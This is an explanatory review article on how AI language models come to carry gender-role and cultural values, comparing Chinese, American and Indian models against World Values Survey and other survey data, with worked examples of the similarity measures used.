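# Which Country's Gender Norms an AI Model Carries When It Gives Advice

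## How a model comes to hold a view on gender roles, and how that view is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to users' messages. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, come from American and Chinese companies, and developers in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Gulf states have built others for people in their own countries. People use them for homework and computer code, but also for advice on marriage, money and family. This advice rests on some idea of what women and men owe each other, and those ideas vary a good deal between and within countries. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to work out whose ideas the models reproduce.

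Suppose a woman asks a model what to do because her husband wants her to give up her job. The model can tell her that her career matters and the decision is hers, or it can advise her to keep the peace. It can also suggest that the couple find an arrangement both can live with, which treats her job as negotiable but probably not his. Even a list of pros and cons implies a position, because the model has to include her husband's wish either as a reason to stop working or as a warning sign about him. Refusing to answer would avoid taking a position but wouldn't help her. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, including one about a woman's career after marriage. No model refused in any of the 840 responses, and on marriage and women's work all three strongly favored the user's autonomy.

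A gender norm is a shared expectation about how women and men behave or should behave. A descriptive norm concerns what people in a group do, for instance that most wives in a town stop paid work when they marry. An injunctive norm concerns what they think people ought to do. Unstereotype Alliance's *The levers of change* (2023) reports an example of an injunctive norm from a survey whose countries included India, Japan, Nigeria and Sweden, in which 51% of men agreed that women should work less and give more time to caring. In the same survey, 91% of respondents called gender equality essential to their country's future, so people can hold both views at once. When a model advises a woman about working after marriage, she may want to know that most wives in her town stop, but the frequency of the practice does not justify recommending that she stop too.

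### Routes into a model

A model gets most of what it has to work with from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It learns which sentences tend to follow one about a wife and her job, without anyone writing a gender norm into it at this stage. Those sentences depend on who wrote the text and in what language. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that most of the model's pretraining data was in English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) analysed text produced by open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and found the models still heavily tilted towards English.

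Kazemi and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the language mix matters. They compared the answers of two OpenAI models with those that people in 21 country-and-language pairs gave to the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running survey of nationally representative samples. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72% of the variance in GPT-4-turbo's accuracy and 44% in that of its successor, GPT-4o. The association is strong for such a crude measure, but the sample is small. Countries whose languages have few websites are also often poor and far from the United States in their values, so some of the effect may come from that distance rather than from a lack of text.

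Next, in post-training, developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate good answers to sample requests. If the people who write those answers tend to respond to a wife's question by affirming her choice, the model will tend to do the same. In preference training, raters bring their own norms to comparing two answers to the same request, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer.

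Some developers also train the model to follow written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a "constitution" that values personal autonomy, and Jeripity Venkata suggests that this helps explain Claude's individualism. The evidence for that is thin, since GPT-5.4, from a different company, scored slightly higher than Claude on the same measure of individualism.

Developers can also take their examples from another model, which is cheap and passes on that model's habits. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. The models became markedly more neutral on contested topics, probably because GPT-3.5 itself tended to hedge or decline. Training on another model's answers is also one possible reason some Chinese and American models resemble each other.

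The last two influences come after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that a company places before her first message. A filter is separate software that blocks or replaces certain questions or answers. Neither changes what the model has learned, but either can change its reply, so the wife could get one answer from a developer's own app and another from a different company's product running the same model. Filters also interfere with measurement. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) considered the risk of triggering them when choosing a survey question for its models.

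### Which stage matters most

Bhatia and colleagues give the most direct evidence, because they saved copies of their models during post-training and questioned each copy. They used small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose. When the smallest Llama trained on WildChat, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of the training steps. When the same starting model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, and its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

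Preference training changed much less. Of the topics with detailed figures, abortion is the closest to gender roles, and support for it rose by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the algorithm. The effect was sometimes larger, and one algorithm moved support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues trace the weak effect to the data. In standard preference datasets, the winning and losing answers usually express much the same values, so the model has little to learn from the choice. When the researchers built a dataset of answers that differed in values, preference training reshaped the model's stances. A rater's opinion about wives and jobs therefore probably affects the model only when she compares two answers that differ on that subject.

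Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, reached a compatible result by another method. They wrote 1,320 questions that name no country, such as what values shape family life, and told each model to choose the country itself. They also compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with their post-trained versions, in English only. Post-training made most models name more countries but spread their answers less evenly among them. Llama 3.1 8B went from 109 countries to 174, while its evenness score, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.66. Mentions were concentrated on the United States and Japan.

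The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish the intermediate versions, so the researchers could see when the narrowing happened. One OLMo model scored 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 at the end. Nearly all of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning.

This evidence is only suggestive for gender. An answer about family life can name Japan without taking a Japanese view of it, and base models needed a reworded prompt because they complete text instead of answering questions. The evidence also doesn't rule out pretraining as a source of a model's views. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) reports that models shifted values along predictable cultural lines in early behaviour, before extensive fine-tuning and safety layers. Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their study. The most likely explanation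 is that pretraining gives a model many possible ways of answering the wife, weighted towards those common in English, and the fine-tuning examples then determine which of them she usually gets.

### Developer, language and user

The developer's country, the language and the user's country often differ, though people speak of "a Chinese model" or "an Arabic answer" as if they went together. American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Sarvam-M, an Indian model, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small, which is French. A woman in Lagos may well be writing to a Chinese model, in English, through an American app, and the model cannot learn from any of those facts what she or her neighbours think about married women working.

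Language is an especially poor guide to country. According to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, WVS teams interviewed people in Arabic in seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, and in Spanish in more than a dozen countries and territories. Because text in a shared language mixes the values of several places, Kazemi and colleagues chose languages spoken mainly in one country. A single country can also have several languages. In Nigeria the WVS used Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, whereas Jeripity Venkata tested advice to Nigerians in English.

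When the user names no country, models often answer as if the user came from a country where the language of the question is official. Across 24 languages, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that between 43% and 78% of answers, depending on the model, referred to such countries. The average for Arabic was 69%, but that figure doesn't show whether the answers referred to Tunisia or Saudi Arabia. Among other countries, five of the eight models in that part of the study named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one had a tie. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests models with questions whose right answer depends on a place the user has not mentioned.

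*Multilingual != Multicultural* compared three model families with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found no consistent link between a model's skill in a language and its fit with local opinion. Google's Gemma models fit better as their language skill grew, but that pattern did not hold across the OpenAI and OLMo models.

Jeripity Venkata's design separates the effects of language and country. He wrote each dilemma in English and in the main language of each country, with or without a country label such as "I am from India." Comparing the labelled English version with the labelled local-language version shows the effect of language once the model knows the country. That effect was small and differed between models. On a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, Claude's advice moved about 0.14 towards collectivism in the user's own language, Gemini's moved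 about as far towards individualism, and GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. For these models, the country label seems to matter more than the language. Its effect was larger in all three, although the size is uncertain because the unlabelled English baseline covered only the United States.

### The World Values Survey

The WVS began in 1981 and has repeated many of its questions in later waves. Wave 7, the source for most tests of AI models, officially ran from 2017 to 2022. GESIS counts 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, while *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* gives 93,728 people in 64 countries, presumably from an earlier release of the data. The Indian interviews took place after the official end, in June and July 2023, and only in Hindi.

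Seven of its questions, between Q28 and Q35, concern gender roles. Interviewers read out each statement and record how much the respondent agrees. Q28 is "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer." Q32 is "Being a housewife is just as fulfilling as working for pay." Q33 is "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women."

Answers differ widely between countries. In China, 59.3% of respondents agreed with Q28 in 2018 (World Values Survey, 2023), compared with 19.5% in the United States in 2017 (World Values Survey, 2024). Answers to Q33 also vary within Europe. In 2022, 41.9% of respondents agreed in Slovakia (World Values Survey, 2024) and 25.5% in neighboring Czechia (World Values Survey, 2023). In Northern Ireland, 5.8% agreed, though the sample had only 447 respondents (World Values Survey, 2024).

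These are unweighted shares of the people interviewed, so they are not population estimates. Chinese respondents answered an interviewer in person, while Americans answered online or by telephone, which may affect how frank people are. The lack of weighting and the difference in interview method can't account for a gap of forty points, though they might account for a gap of five.

A national average can also hide disagreement between men and women. When Pew Research Center (2010) asked whether men should have more right than women to scarce jobs, 92% of Egyptian men and 58% of Egyptian women agreed. In Jordan, 77% of men and 56% of women agreed. Tuning a model to "Egyptian opinion" would require choosing a reference group, the set of people whose views count as the standard. On this question, choosing men instead of women would raise the target level of agreement by 34 points.

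Translation can also change the meaning of an item. Native speakers who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues found that the Vietnamese version of Q28 refers to a mother who spends too much time working, which makes the statement easier to agree with. The Russian word for "housewife" in Q32 is closer in meaning to an owner who is at home. None of the seven items covers the question the wife asked in the opening example. A respondent may believe that children suffer when their mother works and still think the decision is hers.

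The first studies to compare models' answers with surveys of this kind found a Western tilt. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found that the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues reported that a model resembled human respondents less the further their population was from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies (a correlation of −0.70). The later version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao and colleagues, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones. Tao and colleagues suggested that human feedback had pushed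 GPT-3.5 towards secular values. All of these models are now old, and The Economist has since put World Values Survey questions to 25 newer ones, as Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) notes.

### From survey answers to advice

The easiest way to test a model is to give it a survey question. Kazemi and colleagues told the model to answer as a citizen of a given country, in the local language, with a number on the survey's original scale. They averaged three runs and counted an error when the result differed from the national average by at least half of that average. This rule is stricter at the low end of the scale. A miss of 2 is an error where people average 4 out of 10, but where they average 8 it takes a miss of 4. The researchers call the threshold arbitrary. Jeripity Venkata raises a deeper worry, that a model may detect a values questionnaire and give a presentable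 answer that does not match its ordinary advice.

Researchers can also examine open-ended answers instead of questionnaire responses. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 everyday requests for advice, without cultural clues, on topics such as health, business and education. They put these to five models in six languages, translated the answers into English, and had another model guess the cultural setting of each. It could usually match an answer to the language in which it was first written. So a user who switches from English to Hindi also gets a different cultural background. The finding concerns only that background, though, and an answer can mention Indian family life without endorsing any particular arrangement of it.

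A dilemma requires the model to recommend something. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) used 600 real questions from an online forum. They collected free-form advice and also made each of eight models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a softer course such as mediation. Of the methods, this one is closest to what users encounter, but its results are the hardest to compare with public opinion because no national survey covers the same situations.

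Jeripity Venkata reports that advice on a woman's career after marriage was 1.85 points more individualist than local opinion on a five-point scale, the largest gap among his ten dilemmas. But the survey item he cites for that comparison, Q75, measures confidence in universities in the Wave 7 questionnaire, and the item he cites for divorce, Q45, is about respect for authority. The item numbers may be mislabelled and the data correct, but until someone clears that up, the 1.85 figure should carry little weight. The problem doesn't affect his comparison of language and country label, which compares the models' scores with each other and doesn't use the survey.

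Many tests rely on a persona prompt, which tells the model it is a person from a given country or a native speaker of a given language. This avoids translation, but Won and Hu found that it can change the advice. They compared advice written in a language and then translated into English with advice written in English by a model posing as a native speaker of that language. When a user complained of a boyfriend who always answers criticism with "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5 recommended a softer approach when writing in Korean and confrontation when posing in English as a Korean speaker. Across 12 languages and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the persona responses leaned towards confrontation and gave vaguer practical guidance. Won and Hu did not test which version real Korean speakers would recognise, so the result is evidence against treating the two as interchangeable but does not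 show that either is authentic.

A country label is more natural, since users mention where they live, but the model may base its advice on the country's reputation instead of the woman's situation. Durmus and colleagues had already found that asking for a country's perspective could bring out harmful stereotypes. Jeripity Venkata thinks the same happened with Japan, where all three models gave more group-minded advice than his survey figures implied. That finding depends on the doubtful item numbers, however.

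A model judge, a second AI model with a set of scoring instructions, usually then scores the thousands of answers. Its reliability depends on the task. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used one only to identify which country an answer referred to, and it was right 98% of the time on a checked sample. It proved much harder to rate how individualist a piece of marital advice was. The scores from Jeripity Venkata's two judges, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of only 0.575, so each judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's.

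A judge might also give some languages lower scores regardless of what the answers say. Jain and Chopra, whose judge had also graded the quality of answers, tested for this by translating English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English. Answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the judge was not just marking down Hindi. The test does not rule out that the judge applies its own standard of good advice to a wife, learned in the same ways as the model it grades learned its own.

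## Chinese and American models answer the same value surveys

The early studies that found a Western tilt had tested mostly American models, so they left open whether a model built in China would lean towards Chinese opinion. Haslett, Huang and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025). They gave two value questionnaires to ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5, and to ten from American companies, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model they could score answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have since replaced them.

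### How the comparison worked

One of the questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The statements cover care for others, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Haslett and colleagues had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. They also used answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to 19 items in Wave 7 of the WVS. These items ask people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable they find actions such as divorce.

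The models answered in English and in Chinese. In each language, the researchers told each model that it was Chinese or that it was American, or did not mention nationality. They gave each model the questionnaires 20 times in each of these six conditions and averaged the answers.

To compare a model with a person, they standardised each list of ratings by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites. For standardised lists, this equals the ordinary correlation.

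An invented example with three items shows the arithmetic. The figures in brackets are each rating's difference from the average of its own column.

| Action | Respondent A | Respondent B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (+3) | 4 (+1) | 7 (+2) |
| Casual sex | 6 (+1) | 1 (−2) | 6 (+1) |
| Parents beating children | 1 (−4) | 4 (+1) | 2 (−3) |

Multiplying the model's differences by A's, item by item, and adding the products gives 6 + 1 + 12 = 19. Dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths (√14 × √26, or about 19.1) gives a similarity of almost 1. For B, the sum is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3 and the similarity is about −0.33. Dividing by the spread first would not change either result.

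A model that rated the three actions 10, 9 and 5 would get the same two scores, although it rates all of them as more acceptable, including beating a child. The measure shows which actions a respondent finds more justifiable than others, but not the overall level of approval.

### What the models answered

On the WVS items, the models' similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents. The prompts named no nationality, and each group was compared with the models' answers in its own language. The gap differed by only 0.03 between Chinese models (about 0.285) and American ones (about 0.315). On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, and the model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

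Prompting in Chinese moved the models slightly closer to Chinese respondents. Similarity on the WVS items rose by 0.042 when the prompt's language matched the respondent's nationality. Switching from English to Chinese also moves a model away from American respondents, so it narrows the gap between the model's similarity to each group by about twice that amount, or 0.08. Matching the persona to the respondent's nationality raised similarity by 0.038. Both effects were less than half as large on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Oddly, on the WVS items a Chinese persona moved American models towards Chinese respondents slightly more than it moved Chinese models.

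Refusals weaken the WVS result. When the prompt gave no nationality, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused some items, including the one on abortion, in all 20 runs, so Haslett and colleagues had to exclude these five models. The gap of 0.30 rests on the remaining eight Chinese and seven American models, and the excluded models are the ones most reluctant to judge such questions. Some of them did answer when given a persona, and in that analysis of 17 models the same items separated Chinese from American respondents.

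The Moral Foundations result has a different problem, which is that the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen when answers vary more in one country than in the other, so a model could look somewhat American just by giving middling answers. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The WVS items did not have this problem, so they are better evidence despite the refusals.

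Two other comparisons support the result, but only weakly. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Of eight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the United States, and the two DeepSeek models were furthest from China. But each of Hofstede's indices includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites work showing that this leaves the distance between a model and a country undetermined. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared models from the United States, Poland and China with respondents from the same countries. It found the worst fit between a small Qwen model and Chinese respondents, but it tested only one model from each country.

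Haslett and colleagues compared the models only with people in China and the United States. They found that the models are closer to the Americans, but the models might be closer still to Swedes or the Dutch. The models might also resemble some group within China, such as young graduates in large cities, more than they resemble the country as a whole.

### Which items drive the gap

Eight of the 19 WVS items concern sex and family life: homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, casual sex, a man beating his wife, and parents beating their children. The rest cover fraud, theft, bribery, violence, suicide, euthanasia and the death penalty.

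Haslett and colleagues removed the items one at a time and recalculated the similarities to see how much each item contributed to the gap. With all items included, the gap was 0.278. Removing the item on homosexuality reduced it by 0.028, parents beating children by 0.025, casual sex by 0.019, and claiming government benefits without entitlement by 0.018. Abortion and divorce contributed less, at 0.008 and 0.007. No single item accounts for more than about a tenth of the gap.

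The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and beating children and improperly claiming benefits as less justifiable. The item about a man beating his wife was not among the main contributors to this gap. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the statements about care accounted for the largest share of the gap, about a third. Americans and the models rated these statements highest, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Without the statements about authority and loyalty, the models looked even less like Chinese respondents. A test built around duty to the group could therefore make the same models look more Chinese than a test of sexual morality does.

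### Women's work and leadership

None of the 19 WVS items is about whether a wife should keep her job. Haslett and colleagues chose them because they share one question and one rating scale, which excluded the WVS items on working mothers, housewives, scarce jobs and women as leaders. Answers to the chosen items may not predict views on those subjects, since a person may accept divorce and premarital sex and still think that a husband's career comes first.

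Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, put the missing items to two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They report that Gemini and GPT rejected traditional roles more consistently, while the Chinese models gave seemingly contradictory answers. Qwen's answer about men as political leaders conflicted with its answer about men as business executives. DeepSeek's apparent conflict was between its answers on whether children suffer when their mother works and whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work. Those two answers need not contradict each other, since someone can think that children do fine either way and that both lives are fulfilling.

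The study also tells us little about national differences, because Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with those of men and women worldwide. The mixed answers could be closer to either Chinese or American opinion. They also report limiting each answer to three tokens, or word fragments, which seems inconsistent with requesting six ratings in one prompt.

The clearest result on leadership comes from *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which asked ten models, five of them Chinese, whether they agreed in 12 languages that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), every model's average was negative. The Chinese models Qwen3-235B (−1.80) and Kimi K2 (−1.79) disagreed about as strongly as the American Claude Sonnet 4 (−1.82). GPT-5.2 disagreed most strongly (−2.00), while DeepSeek V3.2 (−1.17)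 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (−1.15) disagreed less. The Chinese GLM-4.7 Flash, which often gave no clear answer, had the weakest average (−0.94). Averages varied far more among models from the same country than between the two countries.

Guey and colleagues also reversed the claim so that it favoured women. They interpret the results as partial support for female superiority, but their overall averages are possible only if nine of the ten models also disagreed with this version, though less strongly. The models seem to object mainly to ranking managers by sex, especially to ranking men first. A model could answer this way about managers and still advise a wife to put her husband's job before her own.

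Chinese models' predictions of local opinion may also be more accurate than their own answers are representative of it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions, 11 of them on gender, equality and inclusion, to Qwen3-235B and three American models. They measured whether changing the prompt moved a model's answer towards local opinion, compared with its default answer in English. Across seven languages, asking in the respondents' language moved Qwen's answers away from local opinion by 0.034 on a scale of 0 to 1. Asking Qwen to predict how a person from the country would answer moved them closer by the same amount.

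Across the four models, gender roles were among the subjects where these prompt changes helped most, and China was among the countries where prediction worked best. So a model whose default answers about gender differ from those of Chinese respondents may still predict their answers fairly well when asked to.

A similar gap appears in beliefs about what women and men are like. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) reports that in human data from Hong Kong, women differed from men in emotionality by 0.65 standard deviations. In DeepSeek's answers in Chinese, the difference was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Hong Kong is an imperfect stand-in for mainland China, but the choice of city is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the human data and the model's answers.

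### Studies that find a difference

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to an older version of GPT-4 and to Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. Each model took each test 100 times per language, according to Dolan (2026) in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*.

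In one test, both models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to family or colleagues, and they chose circles that overlapped more when the prompt was in Chinese. In Chinese they were also more likely to attribute people's behaviour to circumstances rather than personality. The difference carried over to recommendations. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT was given two insurance slogans and leaned towards the one about the family's future in Chinese and the one about the customer's own peace of mind in English.

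These findings are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues compared each model with itself across languages. A model's answers can become more group-minded in Chinese and still be closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion in both languages. Haslett and colleagues also found that Chinese prompts moved answers in the expected direction. Because the American and Chinese models shifted in the same way, the experiment by Lu and colleagues provides evidence about the effect of the user's language but little about that of the developer's country.

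The size of the language effect is in dispute. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, gave similar tests with more items to eight newer models, four American and four Chinese. They found little effect of language or origin overall, though individual models showed effects on individual tasks. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own, and some of the changes matter. In the test on explaining behaviour, they told the models, in both languages, to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that such a cue makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so the instruction could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Their study is good evidence that the effect varies between models and tasks, but it does not show that the original result was wrong.

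In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They collected statements from Kialo, an online debating site, and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. Each statement had a score on one or more of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For instance, the American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and the Chinese models disagreed, and Negru and colleagues count the Chinese models' answer as greater acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people.

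But this comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs of models had disagreed. If the pairs agreed on 90 out of 100 statements and the researchers kept only the other ten, the models would look like opposites. The scoring widens the apparent gap further because agreeing and disagreeing with a statement receive opposite scores. The results still indicate which way the models differ, but not by how much.

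When Negru and colleagues included all the relevant statements and prompted each model in its developer's main language, the national pattern became much weaker. One of Hofstede's dimensions concerns achievement and clearly defined gender roles, and negative scores indicate more flexible roles. DeepSeek scored −0.55, which is close to Llama (−0.58) and more flexible than GPT-4.1 (−0.33). Qwen, the other Chinese model, scored 0.0, so DeepSeek was closer to both American models than to Qwen.

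The dimension is also a loose measure of gender norms. For example, agreeing that prisons should focus on rehabilitation moves a model towards the "flexible" end. The scores came from the same four models that Negru and colleagues then tested. Four people checked a sample, but their backgrounds were American and European, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

In a 2024 comparison, Liu and colleagues did find that American models expressed individualist values and Chinese models collectivist ones. Haslett and colleagues point out that the human sample was only 30 Chinese university students. The comparison also included earlier models, such as GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM-2, so a real difference may have existed then and since narrowed.

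### Why Chinese models might lean the same way

Haslett and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data and present their explanations as speculation. The simplest explanation is that developers everywhere need as much text as they can get, and about half of web text is in English. If that were the main cause, models trained on more Chinese text should lean less towards Americans. Chinese developers probably use more Chinese text, but the only sign of a weaker lean in the WVS results is the difference of 0.03.

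Another possible cause is distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the answers of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher usually treats divorce as a private decision, the student learns to do so too, even if no one at the Chinese company has considered the matter. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used GPT output this way, and Haslett and colleagues cite anecdotal reports of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4.

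Distillation could explain why Chinese models resemble American ones, but not where the American models' views came from. There is also some evidence that the Chinese models are more than copies of GPT. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to label news articles as left, centre or right, Qwen and DeepSeek made similar kinds of mistakes on race and immigration, while GPT-4o-mini made different ones. However, the Chinese models may have been distilled from a different GPT model, and labelling news articles is a very different task from judging divorce.

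A third explanation is that companies in both countries train their models to be harmless. This fits part of the Moral Foundations results, because the care statements, which contributed most to the gap, measure something close to avoiding harm. It also fits the models' disapproval of parents who beat their children. It explains less about their views on homosexuality or casual sex, because the developer or rater must first decide whether these count as harmful. Such training could also explain the small gender difference in DeepSeek's answers about emotionality, if raters mark down anything that resembles a stereotype.

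Like Haslett and colleagues, Negru and colleagues think post-training is the most likely source of a model's values, but they use it to explain why Chinese and American models differ rather than why they are alike. Both could be right if developers adjust models' answers on some subjects and not on others. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found that DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most from those of four Western models when the question was in Mandarin and concerned matters such as corruption and governance, and attributed this to politically motivated moderation. Chinese law requires models to reflect socialist values, and developers may have focused mostly on politics. If so, the models' answers about divorce and casual sex would come mainly from shared data and training methods, and no one in China would have chosen them.

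## National models in India, Kenya and Nigeria

Chinese companies train their own large models, yet those models' answers to value questions are still closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's. Many developers in India, Kenya and Nigeria instead start from a foreign model and train it further on text in local languages. This can improve a model's Hindi or Swahili without changing the advice it gives a wife about her job. Two studies have tested whether models adapted to local languages also pick up local norms. One looked at Indian values in general, and the other at who does which kinds of work in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

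### Measuring a lean towards India or the United States

*Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compares Indian models with global ones, with six of each in the January 2026 revision. The Indian models are Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. The global models include GPT-4o and the base models of four of the Indian ones.

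One of their tests used 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ at least moderately. The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 Pew and WVS questions that Anthropic's researchers compiled for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Agarwal and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to every answer option, so that they could compare these probabilities with the spread of answers among Indians and among Americans. GPT-4o is missing from this test because OpenAI does not give outsiders the probabilities this requires.

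The similarity between two spreads, Sim, is 1 minus a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 1 when the spreads are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. The Cultural Alignment Differential, or CAD, is the difference between two similarities:

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

A positive CAD means the model is closer to Indian opinion. But a CAD of 0.1 is a large lean on a question where the two countries nearly agree and a small one where they are far apart. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also divide by the distance between the countries:

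nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

The gap between a model's two similarities cannot exceed the distance between the two countries, so nCAD lies between −1 and +1. It measures the model's lean as a share of the largest possible lean.

As an invented example, suppose a survey asks whether a wife should get her husband's agreement before taking a job, and 80% of Indians and 10% of Americans say yes. The similarity between the two countries is 0.37, so the divisor is 0.63. Model A gives "yes" a probability of 30%, and model B gives it 50%.

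| | Probability of "yes" | Sim to India | Sim to US | CAD | nCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Model B | 50% | 0.73 | 0.62 | +0.11 | +0.18 |

Model A leans 35% of the way towards the United States. Model B appears to lean towards India, but it may have no lean, since it gives each answer 50%, as a model answering at random would. The measure can't distinguish random answers from a real lean, which matters for the smaller Indian models.

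### Indian models and their base models

When the questions were in English and the prompt named no country, no Indian model aligned significantly with Indian opinion. Sarvam-M, the largest, leaned 22% towards the United States. The first version of the study reported leans of at least 47% for every model, much larger than the revised figures.

The similarities behind these scores show what the extra training did.

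| Model | Base model | Sim to India | Sim to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 | | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma 7B | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Airavata | Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gajendra | Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Sarvam-M is closer than Mistral to Indian opinion by 0.11 and to American opinion by 0.12, so the lean towards the United States hardly changed. The three smaller Indian models lost most or all of their base model's lean. Localisation may have succeeded, or these models may spread their probabilities more evenly, as model B does, and so look moderately similar to everyone.

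The second explanation fits the other tests better. Gajendra is more similar to Indian opinion than any other model in the study. But Agarwal and colleagues also gave it 29 short scenes about Indian etiquette, such as a dinner guest starting to eat with her left hand, and asked whether the behaviour was acceptable. It was right 37% of the time, while guessing would score 33%.

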